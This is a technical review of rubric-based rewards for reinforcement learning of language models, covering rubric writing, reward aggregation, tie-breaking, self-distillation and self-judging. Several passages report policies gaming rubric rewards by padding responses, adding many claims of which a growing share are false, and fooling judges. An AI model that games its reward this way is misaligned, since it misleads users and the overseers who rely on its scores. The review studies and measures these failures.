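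Which model wrote the rubrics mattered less than whether it had a reference answer. Without reference answers, rubrics from six models led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. GPT-4o's rubrics led to the highest score, and those of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a higher score (31.9%) than those of a 32-billion-parameter one (31.1%). With o3-mini as the writer, reference answers raised the policy's score from 32.4% to 35.9%.

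The design of the rubric had a similarly modest effect. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while dropping the category labels raised it to 38.8%. Dropping the pitfalls made no difference. The researchers suspect this is because a model can't easily predict which mistakes a policy will make. Confusion about the sign of the pitfalls may also have contributed.

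Rubrics seem most useful when the judge is weak. With Qwen-7B as the judge, a rubric raised the policy's HealthBench score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With Qwen-14B, the score rose only from 24.9% to 25.0%. With GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 25.3% to 27.9%, a relative gain of about 10%. This is well below the headline figure of 31%, so the benefit evidently depends on the setup.

It remains unclear whether expert rubrics are worth their cost. The physicians' rubrics had no advantage in this experiment, even though HealthBench grades with rubrics that physicians wrote. But Rezaei and colleagues found that human-written rubrics did better than o3-mini's on seven of nine measures, with a win rate of 62.2% on general prompts compared with 52.8%. The results may differ because Gunjal and colleagues' rubric writer could draw on answers with expert content, which would mean that the expertise matters more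 than who words the criteria.

### Rubrics from comparisons and from several models

A rubric writer can also compare a preferred response with a rejected one to find criteria that explain the preference. The OpenRubrics dataset (2025) uses this method. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset's two kinds of criteria, hard rules and more general principles. A filter keeps a rubric only if judging with it leads to the labeled preference.

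Criteria found this way are more likely to distinguish between responses than criteria taken from one good answer, which every reasonable response might satisfy. But they can reflect faults in the preference labels. If people tended to choose the longer response, a criterion that rewards extra detail would pass the filter.

RubricHub pools criteria from several models, which should cover more than a single model's criteria would. It then makes the criteria harder, so they can separate good responses from excellent ones. Training with its rubrics raised Qwen3-14B's HealthBench score from 22.8 to 69.3. That is a very large gain, but HealthBench is also graded by rubric, so a policy that has learned to satisfy detailed checklists will do well on it. We can't tell from the score alone how much the medical advice improved.

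### Why a fixed rubric becomes outdated

A rubric written before training can only cover behavior its author expected. As the policy improves, all its rollouts may satisfy a criterion that only some used to satisfy. Under GRPO, that criterion no longer has any effect. The policy also develops new behaviors, good and bad, that no criterion covers.

In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, a prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses mention this. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an accurate but unnecessary remark about solubility in acidic conditions. Both get full marks, so the reward doesn't favor the useful addition over the useless one.

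They also derive a limit on the damage. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, and the rubric contains only some of them. Let $w_I$ be the weights of the missing criteria and $f_I$ the verdicts a judge would have given on them. Training on the rubric leaves out the term $w_I^\top f_I$, so the gradient $g_R$ differs from the true gradient $g_U$ by

$$g_U - g_R = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; w_I^\top f_I(x, y)\big].$$

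Each verdict is 0 or 1, so the missing reward can never exceed the sum of the missing weights in absolute value, $\|w_I\|_1$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2\big]}\;\|w_I\|_1.$$

If two criteria with weights 3 and 2 are missing, the last factor is 5. Adding the one with weight 3 reduces it to 2. This is only an upper bound, and the argument assumes every added criterion belongs to the true reward and has the right weight. A model that generates a bad criterion can make the gradient worse.

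### Finding new criteria in the policy's responses

Rezaei and colleagues' method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria at every training step. For each prompt, the current policy writes eight responses, and a control model, either the starting model or the policy from the previous step, writes another eight. The system pairs the responses, and o3-mini lists the meaningful differences within each pair that the existing rubric doesn't cover, then turns them into criteria with positive weights. Every new criterion must refer to something in one of the two responses, and o3-mini is instructed to write criteria that distinguish real helpfulness from attempts to game the system. After another call removes duplicates, about eight new criteria remain. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, applies them together with the human-written ones, and GRPO updates the policy.

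In the published algorithm, the list of added criteria starts empty at each step. The rubric therefore follows the policy's current behavior and doesn't grow without limit, but a criterion that was useful at an earlier step can disappear.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on their general and expert prompts. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard columns give win rates, one of them corrected for length.

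| Source of reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Expert questions | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| Likert score | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 36.7 | 34.5 |
| o3-mini's rubrics | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 37.1 | 36.6 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
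| OnlineRubrics, control is the starting model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, control is the previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

The largest gain is on AlpacaEval, where OnlineRubrics raised the win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%. After correction for length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%. The human-written rubrics added 16 points to the ordinary win rate and nothing to the corrected one, so much of what the policies learned was apparently to write longer responses.

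Comparing pairs worked better than extracting criteria from one response at a time. This seems reasonable, since a model given only one response has to infer what a better or worse one would look like. Many of the new criteria concerned evidence, practicality and organization. Some addressed padding directly, such as a requirement to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration".

The training system for DR Tulu, an open model that researches and writes long reports, also generates criteria from the policy's outputs as training proceeds. These "evolving rubrics" are useful for research reports because important facts may only turn up once the policy starts searching.

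### Training the rubric writer and the judge in turn

OnlineRubrics uses o3-mini to write criteria but doesn't train it to write better ones. Xu and colleagues' Rubric-ARM trains two copies of Qwen3-8B, one to write rubrics and the other to compare pairs of responses. Both first learn to imitate synthetic examples, then train on preference labels from OpenRubrics. In this second stage, the two are trained alternately, so that each learns while the other stays fixed.

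During the judge's training turn, the rubric writer stays fixed and writes one rubric for each response pair, which the system reuses for several updates. The judge receives one reward for choosing the preferred response and another for addressing every criterion before giving a verdict. During the rubric writer's turn, the judge stays fixed. A rubric receives a reward of 1 if this judge reaches the correct verdict with it and 0 otherwise, regardless of how a human would rate the rubric.

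The judge goes first because its training signal is less noisy. Let $p(r)$ be the probability of a correct verdict with rubric $r$, and let $u_j$ and $u_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct verdict and of the rubric. With a fixed rubric, the variance of the judge's gradient is

$$p(r)\,(1 - p(r))\,\|u_j\|^2.$$

The rubric writer's gradient has the variance

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[p(r)\,(1 - p(r))\,\|u_r\|^2\big] + \text{Var}_r\big(p(r)\,u_r\big).$$

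The second term exists because different rubrics lead to different success rates. The writer's signal is therefore noisier than the judge's, unless the judge's gradients are much larger than the writer's, and an unreliable judge would add more noise. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy over ten sets of comparisons from 74.8% to 72.4%.

An untrained Qwen3-8B, prompted to write rubrics and then judge, averaged 58.9% on the same comparisons. Rubric-RM, an earlier system that learned only by imitation, reached 70.1%. Alternating reinforcement learning added 4.7 points to that, and a vote of five judges added another 1.4. Rubric-ARM's reasoning is short, so it needed only 33.5 seconds for 100 comparisons, while RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge that reasons at length, needed 171 to 260 seconds, depending on the version.

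One comparison shows how a rubric can help. The prompt contains remarks about the suffering that wars cause, followed by a question about whether a thumb war is violent. One response discusses armed conflict, and the other explains that a thumb war is a harmless game. A judge without a rubric chose the response about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM first wrote six criteria, starting with a hard rule that the response must address thumb wars, and then chose correctly.

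Xu and colleagues also used Rubric-ARM to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. Qwen's average score on tests of instruction following and chat rose from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when RM-R1 supplied the reward. On AlpacaEval, its length-controlled win rate rose from 36.2% to 44.8%, so longer responses don't explain this gain.

The benefits for creative writing are smaller. In a test on creative and other writing, Rubric-ARM chose the preferred text 63.2% of the time, compared with 60.3% for Rubric-RM. Policies trained with Rubric-ARM by DPO scored 39.0 to 39.3 on a creative writing benchmark, and one trained with Gunjal and colleagues' method scored 38.8. Rubric-ARM learns to write rubrics from a fixed set of preferences before the policy trains. It writes new criteria for every prompt, but it isn't trained on mistakes the policy starts to make later. In Xu and colleagues' tests, performance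 still improved over three rounds of DPO.

### Learning criteria from expert writing

In *Aligning Autoresearch* (September 2026), Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta report a more basic problem with standard rubrics for writing. They removed an abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from a published computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. The judges read every pair in both orders and preferred the model's section to the expert's 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on the combination of writer and judge. When GPT-5.6 generated rubrics for the sections, the model's version scored higher every time.

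This may be because their own starting rubrics were long checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. A model that summarized the whole paper in its introduction met many of the criteria, while the original introduction lost points for details the author had deliberately left out. Training a policy on this reward would teach it to write more introductions like the model's.

Li and colleagues assume that the models' sections were no better than the originals, but they report no test in which people compared the two, so the models' sections may have been better. *LitReview Arena* (2026) reports such a comparison for literature reviews. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but a Qwen judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2's drafts. The judge agreed fairly well with experts about which reviews covered the expected literature (a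 correlation of 0.55), but it was much worse at telling good analysis from plausible mistakes.

Li and colleagues address this by treating the expert's text as the answer that should win. A language model writes rubrics from a set of instructions, which another model, Kimi-K2.6, repeatedly revises. Kimi-K2.6 receives the gap between the scores for the expert's text and the model's, along with the examples where the gap is worst. It has to widen the gap based on quality, not superficial signs of machine writing. The instructions have a maximum length, so Kimi-K2.6 can't just keep adding requirements.

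The first test used 52 sections from 13 papers, five of which were held out for validation. On those five, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 initially outscored the experts by 4.2 points. The experts moved ahead in the fourth round of revision, and their lead peaked at 2.76 points in the fifth. Most of the change came from the model's scores, which fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the experts' scores rose from 3.4 to 5.0. The new rubrics rewarded selective, concise writing with precise detail that belongs in the section.

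A criterion can separate experts from models by picking up any habit that differs between them, even one unrelated to quality. Li and colleagues checked for this with papers of low, medium and high writing quality. The human lead over GPT-5.6 grew with quality, from 0.37 to 0.95 to 1.39 points, as expected if the rubrics measure something about good writing.

They then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on 2,244 sections, using a much larger Qwen model as the judge. After the first round, they learned new rubrics against the improved policy, trained on both sets, and learned a third set for testing only. GPT-5.6 did the final grading. Scores are scaled so that the expert originals get 10.

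| Policy | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first rubrics | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first and second | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

These results are unusually direct evidence that a fixed rubric becomes outdated. After training on the first set of rubrics, the policy scored higher than the experts on that set, but its writing scored worse than before on the second set and no better on the third. Its score on the rubrics kept for testing improved only after the second round of training, when it tied with Claude 5.5 Opus at 9.6.

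In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained policy to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on story continuations. One of them, Jason Weston, claimed that they had solved the problem of "AI slop". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that the only human evidence is these 38 judgments, all from the researchers. They also compared the policy with the untrained model, so the results don't show that people find its writing as good as an expert's.

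The results for other kinds of writing vary. With one round of training, the score for stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2, above every frontier model tested. For Wikipedia articles it rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The story rubrics also missed an increase in sentence length, which a simple program could measure. The trained policy's sentences averaged 27 words, up from 13 before training and compared with 17 in the human originals. A second reward, computed from statistics such as sentence length, brought the average down to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

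The quality of the judge still matters after the rubrics have improved. Li and colleagues gave four judges the expert-aligned rubrics and had them compare experts' writing with Muse Spark 1.1's. All four favored the experts on paper sections. On stories and Wikipedia articles, only Qwen3.5-27B favored Muse Spark 1.1, by 0.55 and 0.39 points. They also trained Qwen3.5-27B as the policy, so self-judging would probably have rewarded the wrong writing on two of the three tasks, even with good rubrics.

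## From rubric verdicts to a policy update

A judge applying a rubric produces a list of verdicts for each rollout, but GRPO needs a single number. How the system collects and adds up the verdicts can change which rollouts the policy learns to favor.

### The reward formula and a worked example

A rubric gives criterion $k$ a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something a response should do and negative for something it shouldn't. The judge returns $g_k = 1$ if the criterion's description holds for the response and $g_k = 0$ if it doesn't. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns these verdicts into a reward:

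$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{k:\, w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

A response earns the weight of every positive criterion it meets and the absolute weight of every negative criterion it avoids. Dividing this total by the sum of all the absolute weights keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and one negative criterion with weight −2, so a perfect response earns 12 points. The policy writes four rollouts.

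| Rollout | Meets criterion 1 (5) | Meets criterion 2 (3) | Meets criterion 3 (2) | Commits the error (−2) | Reward | Advantage | Advantage after one false verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.67 |
| B | yes | no | yes | no | 0.75 | 0.26 | −0.33 |
| C | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.67 | −0.09 | −1.00 |
| D | no | no | yes | no | 0.33 | −1.49 | −0.33 |

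The rewards have a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.24, which gives the advantages in the second-to-last column. The update makes A much more likely and B slightly more likely.

In the last column, the judge has wrongly credited D with the first criterion. D's reward rises to 0.75 and the group mean to 0.79, so B is now below average. The update makes B less likely, although B's text and verdicts have not changed. B and D also receive equal penalties, even though only B met the most important criterion. In a group of 16 rollouts, the same error would shift the mean only a quarter as much.

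Some errors of this kind average out. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the errors on different criteria are independent and each has variance $\tau^2$, the variance of the reward is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_k |w_k|\big)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}.$$

The rubric above has an $M_{\text{eff}}$ of 144/42, or about 3.4, so its four criteria reduce noise about as well as 3.4 equally weighted ones. If the judge is too lenient on every criterion, its errors aren't independent, and adding criteria does not remove them.

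A common alternative formula, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) treats as the standard choice, subtracts the weights of committed errors from those of the criteria met, divides by the total positive weight, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The four rollouts would then receive 1.0, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. Their advantages would be the same as before, because the two formulas differ only by a constant and a scale factor, which GRPO removes. Clipping changes only negative scores. A rollout that meets no criterion and commits the error would score −0.2, which clipping raises to 0, the same reward as a rollout that meets no criterion but avoids the error.

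Under either formula, meeting other criteria can offset a serious error, so C commits the error and still scores twice as high as D. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, lets a confirmed pitfall cancel the credit for everything else. Under that rule, C would score 0 and fall below D. This seems right for a dangerous dose but too harsh for a small lapse in style, and a mistaken verdict on the pitfall also distorts the score far more.

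### One judge call or one per criterion

A judge can give one overall score with the rubric in view, return a separate verdict for every criterion in one reply, or evaluate each criterion in a separate call. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally against a single overall verdict when a judge compares two rollouts. With $K$ equally weighted criteria, a difference on one criterion contributes only $1/K$ of the overall difference, and the information the verdict gives about that criterion shrinks roughly as $1/K^2$, or to about a hundredth for a ten-criterion rubric. Gunjal and colleagues nevertheless got their best results from overall scores, so the loss may matter less in practice.

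A judge can give verdicts on all of a rubric's criteria in one call, or each criterion can get its own call. Bhattarai and colleagues score 64 prompts with 32 rollouts each in every training step, which takes 2,048 calls if each call covers a whole rubric. Their rubrics have 5 to 10 criteria, so separate calls would take about 10,000 to 20,000. The usual reason for making separate calls is to avoid the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others.

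Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured the difference with three inexpensive judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, on 5,003 verdicts with human labels. Separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.23 to 1.82 times as much, because output tokens make up most of the cost and a judge writes an explanation for every criterion either way.

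Accuracy was similar whether the judge assessed each criterion in a separate call or the whole rubric at once. Across nine datasets and three judges, the two methods differed significantly in only four of 27 comparisons. Judging the whole rubric at once was about six points better for two judges on essays by language learners, but 5.3 points worse for one judge on long answers to questions and 4.5 points worse for another on chatbot replies. These results give little evidence that a halo effect justifies separate calls. One practical advantage of separate calls is that a failed call loses only one verdict, whereas five failed whole-rubric calls to the DeepSeek judge lost 24.

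Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two "decision models", classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The language-model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons with them. Using decision models would make it cheap to judge many more rollouts. But the tests used fixed responses, and nobody had trained a policy to raise the scores these classifiers give.

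A second judge would also catch fewer errors than one might hope, and could easily repeat a false verdict like the one on rollout D. When Jev, one of the two classifiers, was confident and wrong, the language-model judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

### Yes/no and graded verdicts

Yes/no verdicts are easy to define, but they discard information. A response that explains half of a mechanism gets the same verdict as one that omits it, so the policy gets no reward for the partial explanation. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) points out that, more generally, scores can change a lot above or below the passing mark without changing any verdict. A graded scale would register these changes.

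Bhattarai and colleagues let the judge award any part of a criterion's weight. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions that a model had written from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. Only the judge saw the source passage. The policy's score on new rubrics rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, though the same judge supplied the training rewards and graded this test. On GPQA-Diamond, whose multiple-choice answers can be checked automatically, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 32.3%. They ran no comparison with yes/no verdicts, so the gain can't be attributed to partial credit.

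According to *Autorubric* (2026), language-model judges tend to choose the ends of a graded scale, and coarser scales only partly help. A five-level scale may therefore behave much like a yes/no question with some noise in the middle.

### Ties and RUBRIC-ARROW

Adding up yes/no verdicts often gives different responses the same reward. The four-criterion rubric above allows 16 patterns of verdicts but only 10 different totals. A response that meets only the first criterion and avoids the error gets 7 points, and so does one that misses the first criterion and does everything else right. When two responses tie, the policy can't learn from the reward which one is better.

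Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, use the judge's token probabilities to separate such responses. Their system trains a rubric writer and a judge in turn on preference labels, like Xu and colleagues' Rubric-ARM, but the judge scores one response at a time. For each criterion, the system reads off the probabilities of "true" and "false" at the point where the judge gives its verdict. The response's score is the weighted average of the differences:

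$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k \left(p_k^{\text{true}} - p_k^{\text{false}}\right)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

A criterion that the judge marks "true" with probability 0.98 therefore scores 0.96, and one it marks "true" with probability 0.70 scores only 0.40.

The table shows how many pairs of responses the method ranked correctly, and how many it ranked correctly with random numbers in place of the probabilities. Each pair had a known preference.

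| Benchmark | Result with yes/no verdicts | Pairs | Correct with probabilities | Correct with random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoBench | Tie | 140 | 98 | 63 |
| InfoBench | Correct | 312 | 305 | 160 |
| InfoBench | Wrong | 36 | 5 | 12 |
| IFBench | Tie | 115 | 68 | 67 |
| IFBench | Correct | 255 | 234 | 130 |
| IFBench | Wrong | 74 | 13 | 38 |

More than a quarter of the pairs were ties. On InfoBench, using the probabilities raised accuracy from 78% to 84%, if each tie counts as half a correct answer. On IFBench, the probabilities resolved ties no better than random numbers did, and overall accuracy rose only from 70.4% to 70.9%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the judge's confidence is meaningful, but only the InfoBench ties clearly support this.

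GRPO with the complete RUBRIC-ARROW system as its source of reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on instruction following and chat from 56.1 to 65.4, compared with 63.0 for a scalar reward model. No run used the same judge with yes/no scores, so it's unclear how much the probabilities contributed. The probabilities might also do harm in some groups, because a confident judge puts nearly all its probability on one word, which leaves GRPO only tiny differences between scores to amplify.

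*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) describes another way to get more out of the same verdicts. It applies a model from educational testing to rubric criteria. In that model, each question has its own difficulty and its own power to separate strong students from weak ones. Policies trained this way scored 1.7 points higher on average than those trained with plain GRPO, and their typical responses were at least 10% shorter.

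### Criteria that every rollout passes or fails

A criterion has no effect on the update if all the rollouts in a group get the same verdict. Suppose the rubric above gains a fifth criterion with weight 4, and all four rollouts meet it. Their points rise from 12, 9, 8 and 4 to 16, 13, 12 and 8, and the maximum rises to 16. Each rollout is as far from the average in points as before, so the advantages stay the same. They would also stay the same if no rollout met the criterion, or if its weight were 40.

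In *RuACT* (2026), researchers at Zhejiang University and Huawei measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen3-4B on Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions, with eight rollouts per question. All eight rollouts passed a criterion in 35.7% of cases, and none did in 25.2%. About 61% of the verdicts therefore gave the policy no training signal.

The two kinds of inactive criterion have different causes. When no rollout met a criterion, the model could usually meet it but didn't do so unprompted. On a sample of 100 such cases, adding the criterion to the prompt raised the success rate from 1.1% to 91.3%. Sampling 64 more responses without that addition produced a successful one for only 21% of these criteria. When every rollout passed, the criterion was often too coarse to separate better responses from worse ones. A second judge that gave graded scores found differences in quality in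 71% of these cases.

RuACT splits a criterion that everyone passes into finer "child" criteria. Another model proposes them, and the system keeps up to three that some current rollouts pass and others fail. With a weight $w$ on the parent, the parent's verdict $e$ and the children's verdicts $e_1, \dots, e_m$ contribute

$$w\left[(1 - \lambda)\,e + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} e_k\right], \qquad \lambda = 0.5,$$

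before the usual division by the total weight. If the parent has weight 4 and two children, a rollout that passes everything gets 4 points, one that fails a child gets 3, and one that fails both gets 2. The children share the parent's weight, so splitting a criterion doesn't make it more important.

When every rollout fails some of the criteria, RuACT adds up to three of those criteria to the prompt as a hint and has the policy write another response. If this response scores higher than all the ordinary rollouts, RuACT trains the policy without the hint to match the token probabilities it had with the hint. Otherwise it skips this training step, because a response can meet a criterion it had failed and get worse in other ways. Only 45% of the hinted responses scored higher than all the ordinary rollouts.

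Averaged over four medical and scientific benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 52.8% before training, 56.5% after plain GRPO and 59.1% after RuACT. Either half of RuACT alone reached about 57.5%. The researchers matched training steps but not compute, and RuACT needs extra generation and judging. On the two medical benchmarks, a much simpler method, which replaces groups of responses that all have the same total reward, averaged 47.8%, against 48.2% for RuACT and 45.6% for plain GRPO.

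Another test shows why breaking ties isn't enough. It compared reward rankings with an independent judge's rankings of the same responses. Child criteria raised the share of pairs with different rewards from 66% to 89%, and agreement with the judge from 57.7% to 60.8%. Shuffling the children separated slightly more pairs (90%), but agreement fell to 53.6%. With the unshuffled children, agreement was still only about 11 points above chance.

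### RLR3: a checker where possible, a judge otherwise

Many rubrics contain criteria that a program could check. In the bicarbonate rubric, a program could compare the dose with the range a doctor would accept, but a judge must assess the explanation of why the first correction should be partial. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a project at Huawei, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose between a program and a judge for each criterion. They call the method RLR3 and use it to train models that answer questions about images.

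For a checkable criterion, a language model first extracts the relevant value from the response, such as a time, a number or the position of an object. A checker then compares it with the correct value. The language model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it. The value to extract must appear in the response itself. The criterion "The response correctly states that the man wears a red hat" would not qualify, because the language model would have to judge whether the statement is correct, and the checker would only confirm that judgment.

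All other criteria go to a judge, which scores each 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge and the extracting model are the same network, and neither receives the image. A model with the image might work out the answer itself and credit a response that never gave it. About 61% of the criteria in this network's training data were checkable.

RLR3 also changes how the scores combine. It first stretches each criterion's scores within the group, because a transcription with one mistake and another with ten can both score above 0.9. It then sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so extra detail can't make up for a wrong answer. The two rules can interact badly. If all the rollouts score above the threshold on an essential criterion but not equally well, stretching gives the lowest one 0.5, which counts as partly met. A good response that is the weakest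 of its group on two essential criteria would then get no reward.

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-30B on three public datasets and compared RLR3 with ordinary training on checkable final answers, using average scores across 15 benchmarks of visual mathematics, counting, documents and general questions. The model scored 73.5 before this training.

| Training data | Final answers only | RLR3 |
|---|---|---|
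| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains are small but appear on all three datasets. For both methods, Yu and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, so all the trained scores are probably a little high. The comparison also changes several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the checkers contributed.

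A separate test better isolates the effect of the checkers. Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 faulty responses and measured how often the system gave credit it shouldn't have. For responses that reasoned about the problem but never gave a final answer, the rate was 11.5% with checkers and 15.1% when the model did all the judging. For responses written to fool the system, the rates were 18.0% and 21.2%. Accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95% either way, so testing only those would have missed the benefit.

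Nearly all these questions have one correct answer, which makes them easier than medical advice or essays. The method helps less as the share of checkable criteria falls, and that share may be close to zero for a short story.

### Credit assignment

GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of a rollout, however carefully the reward is built. Rollout C met the two most important criteria and made one error. Its advantage of −0.09 slightly lowers the probability of the whole response, including the passages that received 8 points. If rollout A contained a false statement that no criterion covers, the update would reinforce that statement as strongly as the rest of the response.

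Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a long sequence led to the result. GRPO solves it only statistically. If responses with a certain kind of warning score higher across thousands of groups, the warning gradually becomes more likely, while irrelevant sentences become more likely in some groups and less likely in others. Longer responses and rubrics with more criteria require more rollouts. A sentence that often appears in good answers without improving them can also become more likely.

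The judge often identifies the sentence that fails a criterion but does not pass this information on. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses it. The policy writes its reasoning in numbered steps, the judge links each criterion to the step it concerns, and all the tokens in that step share the resulting signal. This suits solutions that divide into steps, but it would be harder to apply to a criterion such as "the tone fits a worried patient", which a response meets or fails as a whole.

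### Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (RGSD; Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by not computing a reward. It starts from the same observation as RuACT's hints, that models do far better when they can read the rubric. Adding the rubric to medical prompts raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 45 points. RGSD trains the model to write more as it would with the rubric in view, even when it sees only the question.

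The method is on-policy distillation, as in DeepSeek-V4, except that the teacher's advantage comes from its prompt and not from better training. Student and teacher start from the same weights. The student, which sees only the prompt $x$, writes one response $y$. The teacher, whose weights stay frozen, also sees the rubric $\mathcal{C}$. Training minimizes the average difference between their token probabilities:

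$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, \mathcal{C}, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Here $T$ is the length of the response, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and $D$ is a capped version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average. Suppose a student's answer to the bicarbonate question has reached the words "the first dose should be". A teacher given the criterion about 150 milliequivalents would assign "150" a higher probability than the student does, and the loss would raise the student's probability of "150" at that position.

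The researchers compared RGSD with GRPO on four small Qwen models. GRPO used 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and GPT-5.4 graded the final responses. On medical benchmarks, GRPO improved the models by 5.9 points on average and RGSD by 6.1. On scientific ones, the gains were 4.5 and 4.9. Most results come from single runs, so the two methods are effectively tied. But RGSD needed no judge calls for training, while GRPO needed about a million for the medical training and 1.6 million for the scientific training, even with one call per rollout.

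The models in the medical runs with Qwen2.5-7B also differed in what they wrote. RubricHub and HealthBench scores are percentages from the checkpoint in each run that scored highest on RubricHub. The claim counts come from the last checkpoint the researchers audited.

| Measure | Untrained | GRPO | RGSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricHub, medical | 25.1 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| HealthBench | 23.5 | 32.9 | 30.1 |
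| Medical claims per response | 15.8 | 38.4 | 25.8 |
| Share of claims that are false | 30.5% | 45.1% | 35.1% |

These figures imply roughly 5 false claims per response before training, 17 after GRPO and 9 after RGSD. A language model identified and checked the claims, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the gap is large. A reward that gives points for each thing mentioned favors responses that mention more. RGSD gives no such points, though its responses also became less accurate.

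RGSD can only teach a model what it can already do with the rubric in its prompt. The students recovered only about 20% of the benefit of seeing the rubric on medical prompts and 11% on scientific ones. RGSD can also lose its advantage over GRPO when the judge is better. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, GRPO roughly matched RGSD on medical prompts (36.7 against 36.8) and beat it on scientific ones (39.2 against 35.9). The researchers recommend RGSD where judging is expensive or unreliable. Measuring how much the rubric helps when it's in the prompt is an easy first test because it requires no training.

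## What goes wrong when a model grades its own work

A policy that grades its own essay has no information that it lacked while writing. Self-judging can still improve the policy, because recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one. But training then reinforces whatever the judge rates highly, including answers that it overrates.

### The generation–verification gap

Finding a route that visits every point of a large network exactly once can take an enormous search, while checking a proposed route only means following it. The difference between the two abilities is the generation–verification gap. *Rubric Curriculum RL* defines it in a way that also works for stories and advice. Let $Q(x, y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, between 0 and 1. The model's generating ability is the average quality of one response. Its judging ability is the average quality of the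 response $y_{i^*}$ that it picks from $N$ of its own:

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(x, y)\big], \qquad V_N = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(x, y_{i^*})\big].$$

The model has a gap if $V_N > G$ for some $N$. Suppose four drafts of a story have qualities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, with an average of 0.55. A model that picks at random gains nothing on average. One that picks the third draft gains 0.05, and one that picks the fourth, which is the best, gains 0.25.

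The researchers tested this on short fiction, using GPT-5.2's scores as a proxy for true quality. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, each compared every pair of their own drafts and picked the draft with the most wins. GPT-5.2 preferred the picks to single drafts more than half the time, even when the model had only two drafts to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of drafts and was larger for the 8B model.

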